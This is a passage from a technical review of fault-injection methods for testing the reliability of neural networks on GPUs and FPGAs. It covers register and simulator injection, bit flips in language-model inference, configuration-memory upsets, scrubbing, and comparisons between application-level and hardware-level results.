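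The calculation also assumes that each layer launches the kernel exactly once, which can fail. In *Effective Fault Effects Evaluation for Permanent Faults in GPUs executing DNNs* (Guerrero Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and Sonza Reorda, 2025), AlexNet's first convolution ran as two kernels on an RTX 3060 Ti and as one on a Jetson Nano. Even on a single GPU, the software may choose different kernels in the profiling run and the injection run, so that the fault is injected in the wrong place or is not injected at all.

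Jia and colleagues built TensorDynamic to avoid this mismatch. The user specifies which kernel launches belong to which layer, for example launches 210 to 220 for a certain convolution. During inference, the tool counts launches until it reaches the chosen kernel in that range. It then finds the chosen HMMA instructions and corrupts their destination registers in the first $N$ threads that execute them. With three instructions and $N = 100$, it injects 300 faults into one kernel. Each fault either flips a bit or multiplies the register's value by a factor.

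The tool finds and corrupts an instruction in the same pass, so it doesn't need a separate instruction profile that could go out of date. But users typically get the launch ranges from an earlier run of PyTorch's profiler, and those ranges can go out of date for the same reasons as the number 104.

Injecting many faults per run saves time, but faults in the same image interact (those in different images of a batch don't), so the accuracy loss can't be split into the effects of single faults. The first $N$ threads probably favour certain parts of the layer's output, because GPUs tend to start low-numbered thread blocks first, although Jia and colleagues argue that scheduling varies enough between runs to make these threads a random subset. TensorDynamic also has a slower mode that gives exact control by profiling before it injects, as NVBitFI does. Jia and colleagues used the faster mode to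 compare instruction-level with application-level injection, and found that application-level injection usually overstated the damage.

### Flipping bits in a simulated GPU

Instruction-level tools cannot corrupt a cache or an unused register. A simulator can represent both, because it models the GPU's storage cycle by cycle. Sartzetakis, Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2022), in *gpuFI-4*, added fault injection to a simulator called GPGPU-Sim 4.0. Their tool can flip bits in:

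- the register file
- shared memory, which the threads in a block use to exchange data
- local memory, which is private to each thread and sits outside the chip
- the L1 data and texture caches of each SM
- the L2 cache, which all SMs share

To inject a register fault, the tool stops at a chosen cycle, picks a running thread at random and flips a bit in one of its registers. The simulator creates registers only for running threads, so there are no unused ones to hit. Sartzetakis and colleagues correct for this afterwards:

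$$\text{AVF} = F \times \frac{\text{registers per thread} \times \text{average running threads per SM}}{\text{registers per SM}}$$

Here $F$ is the share of injected faults that cause a failure. Suppose a kernel uses 32 registers per thread and keeps 1,024 threads running on an SM with 65,536 registers. Half of the registers are in use. If 20 percent of the injected faults cause a failure, the AVF is 10 percent, because a flip in the unused half is harmless.

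Caches need a different workaround because the simulator records which addresses they hold but not the data. The tool marks the cache line that contains the chosen bit. If the program reads the line, the tool flips the bit in the data that the program receives. If the program overwrites the line or the cache replaces it, the tool removes the mark, and the fault has no effect.

Sartzetakis and colleagues tested 12 general GPU programs, with 3,000 runs for each kernel and hardware structure. The register file's AVF ranged from 0.4 to 28.6 percent and depended far more on the program than on the GPU. In one image-processing program, the L2 cache accounted for 63 percent of the chip's total vulnerability and the register file for 32 percent, so a study of registers alone would have missed most of the vulnerability. In a heat simulation, the register file accounted for 71 percent and the L2 cache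 for 21 percent.

The simulator also revealed faults that changed a program's running time but not its output. On the simulated RTX 2060, these made up about 4 percent of masked faults on average. They are harmless in most settings, but they could matter in a car's perception system, which may have to meet a deadline.

The tested models had the memory sizes of Kepler, Volta and Turing GPUs but ran older machine code. In the mode that imitates SASS, the simulator could only run programs compiled for compute capability below 2.0, NVIDIA's designation for GPUs from before 2010. Sartzetakis and colleagues therefore overstate how well the simulator represents newer GPUs when they say that it supports generations up to Ampere, which dates from 2020. The older code contains no HMMA instructions, since Tensor Cores first appeared in 2017, so these experiments can't show how faults affect a network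 that runs on Tensor Cores.

### What stays out of reach

Instruction-level tools corrupt only registers and other software-visible state, so they cannot directly corrupt a warp scheduler, a pipeline latch or a cache. Some faults in these parts produce a wrong register value, which the tools can imitate. Others may not, such as a scheduler fault that stops an entire warp. Hari and colleagues say that finding out how faults in these parts affect software-visible state requires a low-level simulator or a beam test.

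Tools such as NVBitFI also corrupt only values that are in use. Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) explain in *GPU Reliability Assessment* that NVBitFI therefore measures a software vulnerability factor (SVF), while gpuFI-4 measures an architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) over all the bits in a structure, used or not. The two tools often ranked the same programs differently, so the measures differ in more than scale.

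gpuFI-4 covers most of a GPU's on-chip storage but not its schedulers, pipeline latches or arithmetic circuits. It also leaves out the instruction and constant caches and does not model error-correcting codes, so its results describe an unprotected chip. To reach hardware that is hidden from programmers, Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*, used an RTL model of a GPU.

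| Tool | Where it runs | What it corrupts | GPU generations | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASSIFI | Real GPU | Registers, stored values, addresses | Kepler, Maxwell | Tensor Cores, schedulers, latches, caches |
| NVBitFI | Real GPU | Destination registers | Includes Volta, Turing, Ampere | Unused registers, schedulers, latches, caches |
| TensorDynamic | Real GPU | Destination registers of HMMA instructions | Tested on Ampere | All other instructions, stored data |
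| gpuFI-4 | Simulator | Register file, shared and local memory, most caches | Tested on Kepler, Volta, Turing models | Tensor Core code, schedulers, latches |

### Register faults in six language models

Chai and colleagues describe their work as the first instruction-level study of language-model inference. They tested six models, all small by current standards, on an A100: GPT-2 (124 and 774 million parameters), Llama 3.2 (1.2 and 3.2 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 1.7 billion). In the main experiment, they ran each model 4,000 times, flipping one to eight bits per run. They counted any changed token as an SDC.

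With one flip, 78.3 percent of runs were masked on average. If eight flips acted independently, the share of abnormal runs, meaning SDCs and DUEs together, would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.217)^8 = 0.859$$

The measured share was 85.6 percent, so the flips hardly seem to have interacted.

Most of the abnormal runs with one flip were probably DUEs. In a separate experiment with 3,000 single-fault runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 SDCs. If those 200 are the total for all six models, the SDC rate was 1.1 percent, which leaves about 20.6 percent for DUEs. The results for individual bits, described below, suggest similar rates.

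As the number of flips rose, DUEs increased quickly while SDCs increased slowly or levelled off. Chai and colleagues suggest that crashes ended many runs before they produced a wrong answer. The rates above support this explanation, since with independent faults they would give an SDC share of 1.1 percent for one flip, about 2.2 percent for four and 1.7 percent for eight.

#### Causes and instruction types

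Wrong numbers, typically very large ones, caused 89 percent of the 200 SDCs. The other 11 percent came from wrong but legal addresses, which made the GPU read or write the wrong data without raising an error. Most DUEs came from out-of-range or misaligned addresses, invalid register numbers and illegal operands. GPT-2 was more prone to out-of-range addresses, while the other two families were more prone to invalid register numbers. Chai and colleagues suspect that the newer models' fused kernels use registers more heavily, but they did not test this.

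They also ran 500 injections for each instruction type they studied. Instructions that shift bits, combine them logically or compute addresses (SHF, LOP3 and LEA) were the most vulnerable, but they are rare in these models. Floating-point additions and HMMA instructions are common and were among the least vulnerable. Faults in integer instructions mainly caused DUEs, because integers are often used to compute addresses. Floating-point instructions accounted for 59 percent of SDCs. Oddly, loads from the GPU's main memory were also fairly resilient, even though a load reads its address from a source register.

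These measurements give a shortcut for estimating a whole model's vulnerability, which Chai and colleagues define as the sum of its SDC and DUE rates:

$$V \approx \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of executed instructions that are of type $i$, and $v_i$ is the probability that a fault in one of them causes an SDC or a DUE. For example, if 70 percent of instructions had a vulnerability of 15 percent and the rest had one of 40 percent, the estimate would be 22.5 percent. In the study, the estimates differed from the measured values by less than 7 percent for GPT-2 and by 29.3 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. They tended to be too high but captured the differences between models fairly well.

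#### Bit positions

Chai and colleagues tested every fourth bit from 0 to 28, plus bits 30 and 31, with 500 runs for each.

| Bit | DUE rate | SDC rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 17.15% on average | Below 1% |
| 16 to 28 | 17% to 33.4% | 0.3% to 1.15% |
| 30 | 18% to 30% | Up to 23.4% in GPT-2 and 24.2% in Llama 3.2 |
| 31 | 18% to 30% | Far below bit 30 |

The peak at bit 30, the top exponent bit, matches the application-level findings. Chai and colleagues report that the SDC rate for Llama 3.2 was 95.8 times higher at bit 30 than at the low bits. The peak is not in doubt, but the ratio is imprecise because it implies a rate of about 0.25 percent for the low bits, or only five SDCs in 2,000 runs.

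DUEs were spread much more evenly over the bits, presumably because a flip almost anywhere in an address can make it invalid. Bit 0 had an unusually high DUE rate of 26.4 percent, and alignment is a likely reason. A GPU can load a 4-byte number only from an address divisible by four. Flipping bit 0 or bit 1 always breaks that rule, though the study didn't test bit 1. Flipping bit 4, 8 or 12, which it did test, never breaks the rule.

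The experiment also skipped bit 14, which may be a more serious gap. Some registers in these models hold two 16-bit floats, with bit 30 as the top exponent bit of one and bit 14 as the top exponent bit of the other. There may therefore be a second SDC peak at bit 14 that the experiment could not detect.

#### Components and layers

Chai and colleagues compared each layer's output with its output in a fault-free run to find where a fault had entered the network. This meant they did not have to choose a layer in advance. They then calculated how often a corrupted component output led to a wrong final output.

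The most vulnerable component was the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18 percent of corrupted outputs from this layer changed the answer. The rate was about 3 to 6 percent for attention and feed-forward blocks and generally below 2 percent for normalization layers. The output layer is probably so sensitive because no later layer can mask its errors.

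The pattern across layers was less regular. In Llama 3.2-3B, the error rate was close to 30 percent in the first layer and much lower in the middle and later ones. In GPT2-large, the vulnerable layers were scattered, and most layers of the Qwen3 models stayed below 5 percent. In contrast, Huang, Di and Li found that application-level faults did the most damage in the last few blocks, though the two studies used different models, faults and measures of damage.

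Chai and colleagues conclude that larger models have higher peaks at their critical layers. Some of that difference could be chance, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, and larger models have more layers with fewer injections in each. They ran 5,000 injections per model, which is about 417 per layer for GPT-2 with its 12 layers but only about 139 for GPT2-large with its 36.

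#### Tasks and model size

The last experiment measured how often a model still gave a correct result on six tasks, again with one to eight flips. Performance fell most steeply on WikiText-2, which tests text prediction, and on XSum, which tests summarization. GPT-2's success rate on WikiText-2 dropped from 68.6 percent to below 10 percent. On GSM8K, which tests grade-school mathematics, some models still succeeded in about 60 percent of runs with eight flips.

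This GSM8K result is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which 85.6 percent of runs were abnormal. If the flips acted independently, a 60 percent success rate after eight flips would mean each flip caused a failure only about 6 percent of the time. GSM8K scoring ignores harmless changes in wording, but this can't explain the difference, because crashes probably made up most of the abnormal runs and a crashed run gives no correct answer. The DUE rate must therefore depend heavily on the model and task.

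The comparison between tasks is weak, however, because Chai and colleagues used only one question or passage per task. Running more would have taken too long, because a single XSum passage required trillions of instructions. For the tasks with right and wrong answers, they chose questions that the models reliably answered correctly when no faults were injected. GPT-2 solves only about 1 percent of GSM8K problems, so its question was almost certainly not typical. The scoring also differs, since a change in wording that would lower a summary's score can leave a mathematics answer correct.

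The effect of model size is also unclear. Within each family, the larger model had a lower combined rate of SDCs and DUEs. But in the task experiment, the larger Llama model was more reliable on three tasks and less reliable on the other three. On GSM8K, the larger model was less reliable in every family.

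## How are bits flipped in the configuration memory of an FPGA?

Engineers can deliberately flip a bit in an FPGA's configuration memory using the mechanism that programs the chip. This can change the circuit itself, whereas a flipped bit in a GPU register corrupts data.

### What the configuration bits define

An FPGA contains a few kinds of blocks, repeated many times. The configuration bits set what each block does and how the blocks connect.

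| Block | What it does | What its configuration bits set |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table (LUT) | Computes a small logic function | The output for each combination of inputs |
| Routing | Carries signals between blocks | Which programmable switches join which wires |
| Flip-flop | Holds one bit from one clock cycle to the next | Options such as the starting value |
| Block memory | Holds data such as weights and layer outputs | Options such as the width of each entry |
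| DSP slice | Multiplies and adds in hard-wired circuits | The mode of operation |

The file that holds all these bits is called the bitstream. A frame is the smallest group of bits that the chip can address separately. The Zynq-7020, a small AMD chip that combines an FPGA with Arm processor cores, has 10,008 frames of 3,232 bits each, or about 32 million bits. Recent devices have more than 100 million.

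Most FPGAs store the bits that define the circuit in SRAM, the type of memory that processors use for caches, and radiation flips SRAM cells fairly easily. Normal operation never overwrites these bits, so it doesn't correct a flip in them. A flip in the data held by flip-flops or block memory lasts only until the circuit writes the next value. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions* (Antunes and Podobas, 2026) describes configuration upsets as the dominant cause of failure for SRAM-based FPGAs under radiation, because configuration memory accounts for most of the bits on the chip.

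### How one flip changes the circuit

A LUT with two inputs has four configuration bits, one for each combination of inputs. To make it an AND gate, the bitstream sets the bit for inputs 1, 1 to 1 and the other three bits to 0. Flipping any one of the four bits makes the LUT compute a different function.

| Inputs A, B | AND gate | Bit for 0,0 flipped | Bit for 0,1 flipped | Bit for 1,0 flipped | Bit for 1,1 flipped |
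|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| Function | A AND B | 1 if A equals B | B | A | Always 0 |

If a particle flips the bit for A = 0 and B = 1, the output copies B, which is wrong only for that combination. The LUTs in current AMD chips have six inputs and 64 configuration bits, so a flip affects the output for only one of 64 input combinations, and some combinations may never occur.

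A flip in the routing can do more damage. It can open a switch and disconnect a wire, which affects every value the wire should carry, or it can close a switch and join two signals that should be separate.

These upsets are still soft errors, because rewriting the bit repairs the circuit. But a system usually writes its configuration memory only when it starts up or changes function (Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues, 2025, *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*). Until then, every inference runs on the altered circuit. If the damaged AND gate is part of a multiplier, it can corrupt any product whose calculation gives the gate the inputs A = 0 and B = 1, in every image. At the application level, a stuck bit models this fault more closely than a single flip in a layer's output does.

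### Scrubbing

Scrubbing periodically rewrites configuration memory to remove upsets. A blind scrubber rewrites the bits without reading them, while a readback scrubber first reads them and checks for errors. If a full pass takes 20 milliseconds and the accelerator performs 500 inferences per second, an upset can corrupt up to ten inferences, and about five on average, before the scrubber removes it. Scrubbing repairs only the circuit, so wrong values that the circuit has already written to memory stay there.

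Vacca, Cora and Sterpone (2026) explain in *Never-Stopping Inference* that AMD's standard scrubber, the SEM controller, sits in the programmable logic and is vulnerable to the same upsets. If it fails while controlling the configuration memory, it can lock up the device and force a reboot that takes seconds. Their alternative uses checksums to find the faulty column of a systolic array and reloads only that column while the others keep working. Reloading a column of 22 multipliers took 1.19 milliseconds, compared with 21.79 milliseconds for the whole array.

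Most of the neural-network campaigns described below leave each flip in place for an entire set of test images. They therefore measure the effects of flips without scrubbing. A fault that causes errors on a few images out of hundreds might do no harm in a system that scrubs often.

### An injection with PyXEL

PyXEL is a Python tool from the Politecnico di Torino for analysing and altering AMD bitstreams. Buccellato and colleagues used it to test AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), a ready-made accelerator for neural networks. Each injection had these steps:

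1. Identify the part of the configuration memory that the accelerator uses. This needs doing only once.
2. Pick a random bit in that part and flip it in a copy of the configuration data.
3. Generate a faulty bitstream from the copy and program the FPGA with it.
4. Load the neural network and run it on 500 test images.
5. Compare each predicted class and confidence score with those of the fault-free run, and record any crash or halt.
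6. Begin the next injection from the original configuration data, so that faults don't accumulate.

The boards did all of this without a host computer and spent most of the time reprogramming the FPGA. Across 14 image classifiers, about 86 percent of the flips had no effect on any output.

Step 1 is the difficult one, because vendors don't publish what each bit does. *PyXEL* (De Sio, Azimi and colleagues, 2023) reports that around 90 percent of configuration bits belong to hardware that the design doesn't use, so picking bits blindly wastes most of the injections. AMD's software can produce a list of "essential bits" that might matter, but the list doesn't link each bit to a resource or module. It also includes too many bits, because it covers every tile (a small group of blocks) in which the design uses anything.

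PyXEL works out the missing links between bits and routing switches by comparing tiles of the same type. If a switch is on in one tile and off in another, any bit with the same value in both tiles cannot control that switch. Repeating the comparison over many tiles removes more candidates until only the right bits remain. On AMD's UltraScale+ chips, the tool matched bits to the routing switches in use with more than 98 percent accuracy, in a few minutes per design.

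Knowing which resource a bit controls can help engineers fix a design. De Sio and colleagues tested a circuit with three copies of an arithmetic core and a program that took a majority vote on their outputs. Voting should mask any fault confined to one copy, but 1.12 percent of 10,000 injections corrupted more than one copy and went undetected. Using PyXEL, the team traced some of these cases to single faults that made several copies fail together, which can happen when the copies share routing. They then placed the copies in separate regions of the chip, which used about 2 percent more resources, and found no undetected corruption in a new injection campaign.

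Injectors usually flip one bit at a time, but a single particle can flip several. Before the campaign on the three cores, De Sio and colleagues put an UltraScale+ chip in a proton beam and used PyXEL to read back its configuration memory at intervals. They then injected the upset patterns they had found, including those that affected several bits.

### FireNN puts one layer on the FPGA

*FireNN* (De Sio, Azimi and Sterpone, 2022) describes a platform that also uses PyXEL, though an earlier version, but runs only part of the network on the FPGA. PyTorch runs the rest on an ordinary computer. When the inference reaches the chosen layer, a wrapper sends the layer's input to a Zynq-7020, waits for the FPGA to compute the output, and passes it to the next layer. One layer can therefore be tested on a cheap board that couldn't fit the whole network.

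With this arrangement, a fault can corrupt only that one layer. This is realistic for designs that give every layer its own hardware, but less so for AMD's DPU. The DPU reuses the same multipliers for successive layers, so one faulty multiplier could corrupt many layers.

De Sio and colleagues built the fifth convolution of AlexNet as a circuit that computes with 32-bit floats. They flipped 10,000 random configuration bits, one per run, and tested each faulty circuit on 50 images. They counted an error if any confidence score changed by at least 0.0001 percentage points, and a misclassification if the top class changed on at least one image. Of the flips, 11.05 percent caused an error and 5.12 percent caused a misclassification. Another 0.40 percent made the run time out.

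| Resource | Flips that hit a used resource | Error | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 3,584 | 23.94% | 11.43% |
| LUTs | 1,058 | 10.49% | 3.11% |
| Block memory | 384 | 13.54% | 7.55% |
| DSP slices | 324 | 14.81% | 7.10% |
| Flip-flops | 286 | 10.38% | 4.89% |
| Other | 288 | 9.85% | 9.09% |

Routing had the highest error rate and received the most flips, so it accounted for about three quarters of the errors. Its rate may be highest because a broken connection affects every value that passes through it, while a flip in a LUT affects only one combination of inputs.

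The rows add up to 5,924 of the 10,000 flips. Of the other 4,076, 2,337 landed on bits that don't configure anything and 1,739 on resources that the circuit didn't use. If the team had drawn only from used resources, the error rate for the same accelerator would have been about 19 percent instead of 11. Error rates from two FPGA studies are comparable only if both studies drew from the same kind of bits. The share of flips that land outside the circuit also depends on how full the chip is, and this one layer occupied about two thirds of the chip's LUTs.

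In another campaign, De Sio and colleagues disconnected one routing segment that was in use per run. This caused errors in 59.62 percent of runs and misclassifications in 40.07 percent, often of nearly all the images. Random flips in the routing do less harm on average, presumably because many don't disconnect anything. The results for a layer of ResNet-18 were similar, with misclassification rates of 5.81 percent for random flips and 42.17 percent for disconnected segments.

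### Changing single frames while the circuit runs

With PyXEL and FireNN, the fault is already present when the first image arrives. AMD chips also have an internal configuration access port (ICAP), through which a circuit on the FPGA can read a single frame of the configuration memory, invert a bit and write the frame back while the rest of the chip keeps working.

*From Routing Delay Shifts to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes such an injector for a Zynq UltraScale+ chip. The circuit under test moved data between parts of the chip and was not a neural network. The injector used the ICAP and the SEM controller to alter selected frames near the data connections, usually without stopping the transfers. The researchers could then see whether the flip had slowed signals in the routing and whether it had corrupted a transfer. They restored the configuration or reset the circuit after each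 injection. *Reliability Testing of SRAM-Based FPGA Designs through Fault Injection*, by Aranda, Garcia-Espinosa and Ramírez, describes a simpler method, in which an open-source Python program sends injection commands to the SEM controller over a serial cable.

Writing one frame avoids reloading the whole chip, and the fault can occur in the middle of an inference, as a real one would. But the injector occupies part of the FPGA, so the tested design differs slightly from the one that will go into a car or satellite, and a flip could hit the injector itself. PyXEL leaves the accelerator unchanged but has to reload the whole chip for every fault.

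### Faults that stall the system

A configuration upset can disable the parts of an accelerator that fetch data and coordinate the work. In *Persistent Fault Analysis of Neural Networks on FPGA-based Acceleration System*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built an accelerator on a chip with Arm cores and an FPGA, ran four neural networks on it, and recorded stalls and early terminations as well as lost accuracy. They studied lasting hardware failures, so the faults stayed in place during inference, as configuration upsets do.

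They concluded that these system exceptions affected the system's reliability more than wrong answers did. The main causes were faults in the direct memory access (DMA) unit (which moves data to and from memory), the control unit, and the accelerator's instruction memory. Faults there also caused moderate losses of accuracy in runs that finished.

*Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) describes a very similar platform in more detail. The platform can inject faults into four kinds of memory on the FPGA. It corrupts configuration memory by writing through the ICAP to frames that the user chooses. It corrupts block memory and small memories built from LUTs by applying a separate mask that marks the bits to change. The Arm processor then compares the network's output with a stored reference.

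Beam tests support the finding about control hardware. Antunes and Podobas report that Gao and colleagues irradiated AMD's DPU and found that the upsets that caused system failures mostly affected the data mover and the instruction scheduler, while those that reduced accuracy mostly affected the computing engine.

In some designs, bit flips cause classification errors more often than stalls. *Enhancement of Deep Neural Network Recognition on MPSoC with Single Event Upset* (2023) tested five small networks that recognize handwritten digits, with 50,000 flips of essential bits in each. The system halted in 3.66 to 6.08 percent of runs, depending on the network, and the DMA unit failed to start in another 0.30 to 0.48 percent. The number of mistakes on the 10,000 test digits changed more often than either failure occurred. In FireNN, time-outs were much rarer than misclassifications.

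Part of the difference may come from the hardware. These two designs computed fixed layers, whereas the accelerator that Xu and colleagues tested also had an instruction memory that faults could corrupt. The criteria for an error also matter. The digit study counted even one extra mistake in 10,000 as an error, but it would miss a flip that corrected one digit and spoiled another, because the number of mistakes would stay the same.

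In the digit study, 24 to 33 percent of the flips that changed the number of mistakes reduced it. The paper proposes deliberate bit flips as a way to improve networks with few resources. Its largest reported gain, for one network, is 8.72 percent, which appears to be the relative drop in mistakes. That network made 413 mistakes without faults, and 36 fewer would be a drop of 8.72 percent, which raises accuracy only from 95.87 to 96.23 percent. The flip was the best of 50,000 on one test set, so its gain would probably be smaller on new digits.

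### Emulating a chip before it exists

Flipping configuration bits is realistic when the accelerator will run on the same kind of FPGA in an aircraft, spacecraft or vehicle, because particles will flip the same bits there. Engineers also use FPGAs to emulate a custom chip before it is manufactured. The finished chip will have fixed gates and wires, so a particle won't be able to change an AND gate into a different function by flipping a configuration bit. To inject faults into the emulated chip, engineers usually add injection logic to the circuit description instead and load the enlarged circuit onto the FPGA.

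In *FPGA-Based Emulation and Fault Injection for CNN Inference Accelerators*, Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025) added fault-injection logic to NVDLA, an open-source accelerator that NVIDIA designed mainly for custom chips. Their version has 64 multipliers for 8-bit integers, arranged in eight units of eight. This logic sits at the output of each multiplier and can replace its 18-bit result with zero or another constant. Software on the chip's Arm cores sets which multipliers are affected and the replacement value, so changing the fault doesn't require reprogramming the FPGA.

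The injection logic added little hardware. Forcing a constant chosen in advance took 18 more LUTs than the plain accelerator's 94,438. Letting the software choose the value took 1.7 percent more LUTs and 1.4 percent more flip-flops. Masar and colleagues report 0.71 and 0.31 percent, which appear to be shares of all the LUTs and flip-flops on the FPGA rather than increases over the plain accelerator. ResNet-18 took 4.59 milliseconds per inference, or about 217 inferences per second, with or without the injection logic. They compare this with a software simulator that completed 5.8 runs per second on only two layers.

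In 210 injections, they forced the outputs of randomly chosen multipliers to 0, 1 or −1. With each value, accuracy fell further below the fault-free 75.5 percent as they corrupted more multipliers. When they corrupted one multiplier at a time, some positions were more sensitive than others, but there was no clear pattern.

These experiments show the effect of permanent faults, because each chosen multiplier gave the wrong result throughout the run. To imitate a soft error, the logic would have to change a value in a single clock cycle. Masar and colleagues say users can add other fault models by editing the source code, so the restriction to permanent faults looks like a limit of the first experiments and not of the method.

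De Sio and colleagues also suggest using FireNN for future chips, with disconnected routing standing in for broken wires. This is less convincing as a way to estimate failure rates, because the routing segments of an FPGA don't correspond one to one with the wires of a custom chip. A misclassification rate of 40 percent on the FPGA is therefore weak evidence of how often a broken wire would cause a misclassification on the chip.

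### Hardware that configuration flips don't reach

Configuration bits control only the programmable part of the chip. Flipping one can set a DSP slice to the wrong mode, but it can't reproduce a particle strike on a register inside the slice's multiplier. Configuration bits also don't define the Arm cores, which often prepare the network's input and start the accelerator. Measuring the failure rate of the whole system requires other injectors for these parts, or a beam test.

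Closed designs limit how much an engineer can learn from an injection. AMD supplies the DPU in obfuscated form, so Buccellato and colleagues can use PyXEL to determine that a harmful flip hit the routing, but not whether the affected signal belonged to the scheduler or to a multiplier. Masar and colleagues chose NVDLA partly because they could not modify the DPU to add faults inside its computing units. The tools also depend on the vendor. De Sio, Azimi and colleagues (2025) list AMD's 7 Series, UltraScale and UltraScale+ among the devices PyXEL supports, and other families would need their own map of the bits.

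There is little reason to flip configuration bits on some FPGAs. Flash-based devices keep their configuration in memory cells that particles rarely upset, and antifuse devices use permanent connections. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) tested a flash-based chip in a neutron beam while it ran a spiking neural network, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. They programmed the chip once and never had to reload it. However, 492 bits flipped in the memory that held the network's weights during about seven hours of inference.

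For such a chip, engineers should inject faults into the stored data instead. When Nijsink and colleagues did this at the rate they had measured in the beam, accuracy declined gradually. In the beam itself, two of six longer runs lost accuracy abruptly, and the researchers think faults outside the weight memory may be involved.

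## Do application-level and hardware-level injection give the same results?

The two methods often give different results, and researchers disagree about which one makes a network look more fragile. Buccellato and colleagues, who tested networks on an FPGA, conclude that application-level injection underestimates the impact of faults, while Jia and colleagues conclude from tests on a GPU that it overestimates the impact. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) asked whether both methods favour the same protection against faults. Yang and colleagues compared two hardware-level methods and found that their results also differed.

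| Study | Less detailed method | More detailed method | Programs tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buccellato and colleagues | Weights and layer outputs | Configuration bits of an FPGA | 14 image classifiers | The harsher method depends on how the rate is calculated |
| Jia and colleagues | Layer outputs | Result registers of a GPU's Tensor Cores | 3 image classifiers, 1 object detector | Application-level faults did more damage |
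| Esposito and colleagues | Weights and layer outputs | Stuck bits in GPU registers and arithmetic units | 3 image classifiers | The ranking of protections changed |
| Yang and colleagues | Registers of a real GPU | Storage structures of a simulated GPU | 11 general programs | 23 of 55 pairs of programs changed order |

### Rates per injected fault and per unmasked fault

Buccellato and colleagues ran three 5,000-fault campaigns on each of fourteen classifiers. The first flipped configuration bits in the part of the FPGA that holds AMD's DPU accelerator. The second flipped a random bit in a weight, and the third forced one bit in a layer's output to 1. Each fault stayed in place for the same 500 test images. The table gives the average share of faults with each outcome.

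| Outcome | Configuration bits | Weights | Layer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked (no class or confidence score changed) | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Only confidence scores changed | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Class changed on 1 to 50 images | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| Class changed on more than 50 images | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Crash or halt | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |
| **Changed class or crash, per injected fault** | **13.7%** | **49.7%** | **19.2%** |
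| **Changed class or crash, per unmasked fault** | **98.0%** | **49.8%** | **24.9%** |

The last two rows, calculated from the rows above them, give harmful faults as a share of all injected faults and as a share of unmasked faults, which are those that had some visible effect. Weight flips look more than three times as harmful as configuration flips per injected fault, but half as harmful per unmasked fault.

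Buccellato and colleagues rely on the second calculation. They set aside the difference in masking, attributing it to the test method because many configuration bits don't control any active logic. This is reasonable for measuring how severe faults are once they have a visible effect. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that application-level campaigns underestimate the "overall impact" of faults, because that impact also depends on how many faults have no effect.

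The rate per unmasked fault can also rise without any increase in harm. Suppose that out of 100 faults, 50 have no effect, 40 slightly change a confidence score and 10 change the predicted class. The rate is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. If the chip rounds its results so coarsely that the 40 slight changes disappear, the rate becomes 10 out of 10, or 100 percent, although the number of wrong classes is still 10.

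The difference in number format probably affected these results and may account for much of the contrast between 98 and 50 percent. The DPU computes with 8-bit integers, so a small disturbance often vanishes when the chip rounds a result. The application-level campaigns used the original 32-bit floating-point networks, in which even a flip in a low mantissa bit can slightly change a score. Over half of the application-level faults changed only the scores, compared with 0.28 percent of the configuration flips.

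The comparison also depends on the threshold for harm. If only crashes and faults that change more than 50 images count as harmful, the rates per injected fault are 7.7 percent for configuration bits, 25.2 percent for weights and 6.5 percent for layer outputs. At this threshold, configuration flips look slightly worse than faults in layer outputs, even with the masked faults included.

These percentages are not failure rates, which also depend on the number of exposed bits. Suppose an accelerator had six times as many configuration bits as unprotected weight bits, all equally likely to flip. At the table's rates per injected fault, configuration flips would cause about 62 percent of the harmful faults.

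### Faults in the circuit and faults in the data

The campaigns also injected different kinds of fault. A flipped weight changes one number, while a flipped configuration bit can change a circuit that the DPU uses repeatedly. The results for different parts of the FPGA fit this explanation. Flips in the routing changed the class of more than 50 images in 13.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.3 percent for lookup tables, where a flip affects only one combination of inputs.

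This may also explain why the fourteen networks responded so similarly to configuration flips, although they responded very differently to application-level faults. All the networks received the same configuration faults, and a broken multiplier or data path will harm almost any network that uses it. Buccellato and colleagues infer that the tolerance some networks showed to application-level faults has no counterpart in real hardware. However, the similarity is only weak evidence about soft errors in weights or layer outputs, which leave the circuit intact. It is good evidence that the choice of network matters little when the circuit is broken.

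The application-level campaigns also have problems. The faults in layer outputs were stuck bits, although the paper says they reflect transient computation errors. A bit stuck at 1 has no effect when the bit is already 1, which probably helps explain why these faults were masked far more often than weight flips.

The weight results are also surprisingly severe. A quarter of the flips changed the class of more than 50 images, yet only one random flip in 32 hits the top exponent bit, which usually causes most of the damage. Even if every flip of that bit changed more than 50 images, those flips would account for only about three of the 25 percentage points. One possible cause is that the injector picked a layer first and then a weight within it. It would then often have hit small layers, such as normalization layers, in which a single parameter can affect a whole feature map. Buccellato and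 colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

Testing each fault on 500 images makes "at least one changed class" a strict criterion too. If a fault has a 0.5 percent chance of changing the class of any given image, independently of the others, the chance that it changes at least one of 500 is

$$1 - 0.995^{500} \approx 0.92$$

Such a fault would almost always count as harmful, though it would rarely corrupt any given inference. A soft error in a register typically affects only one inference, so its rate per inference can't be compared with these figures.

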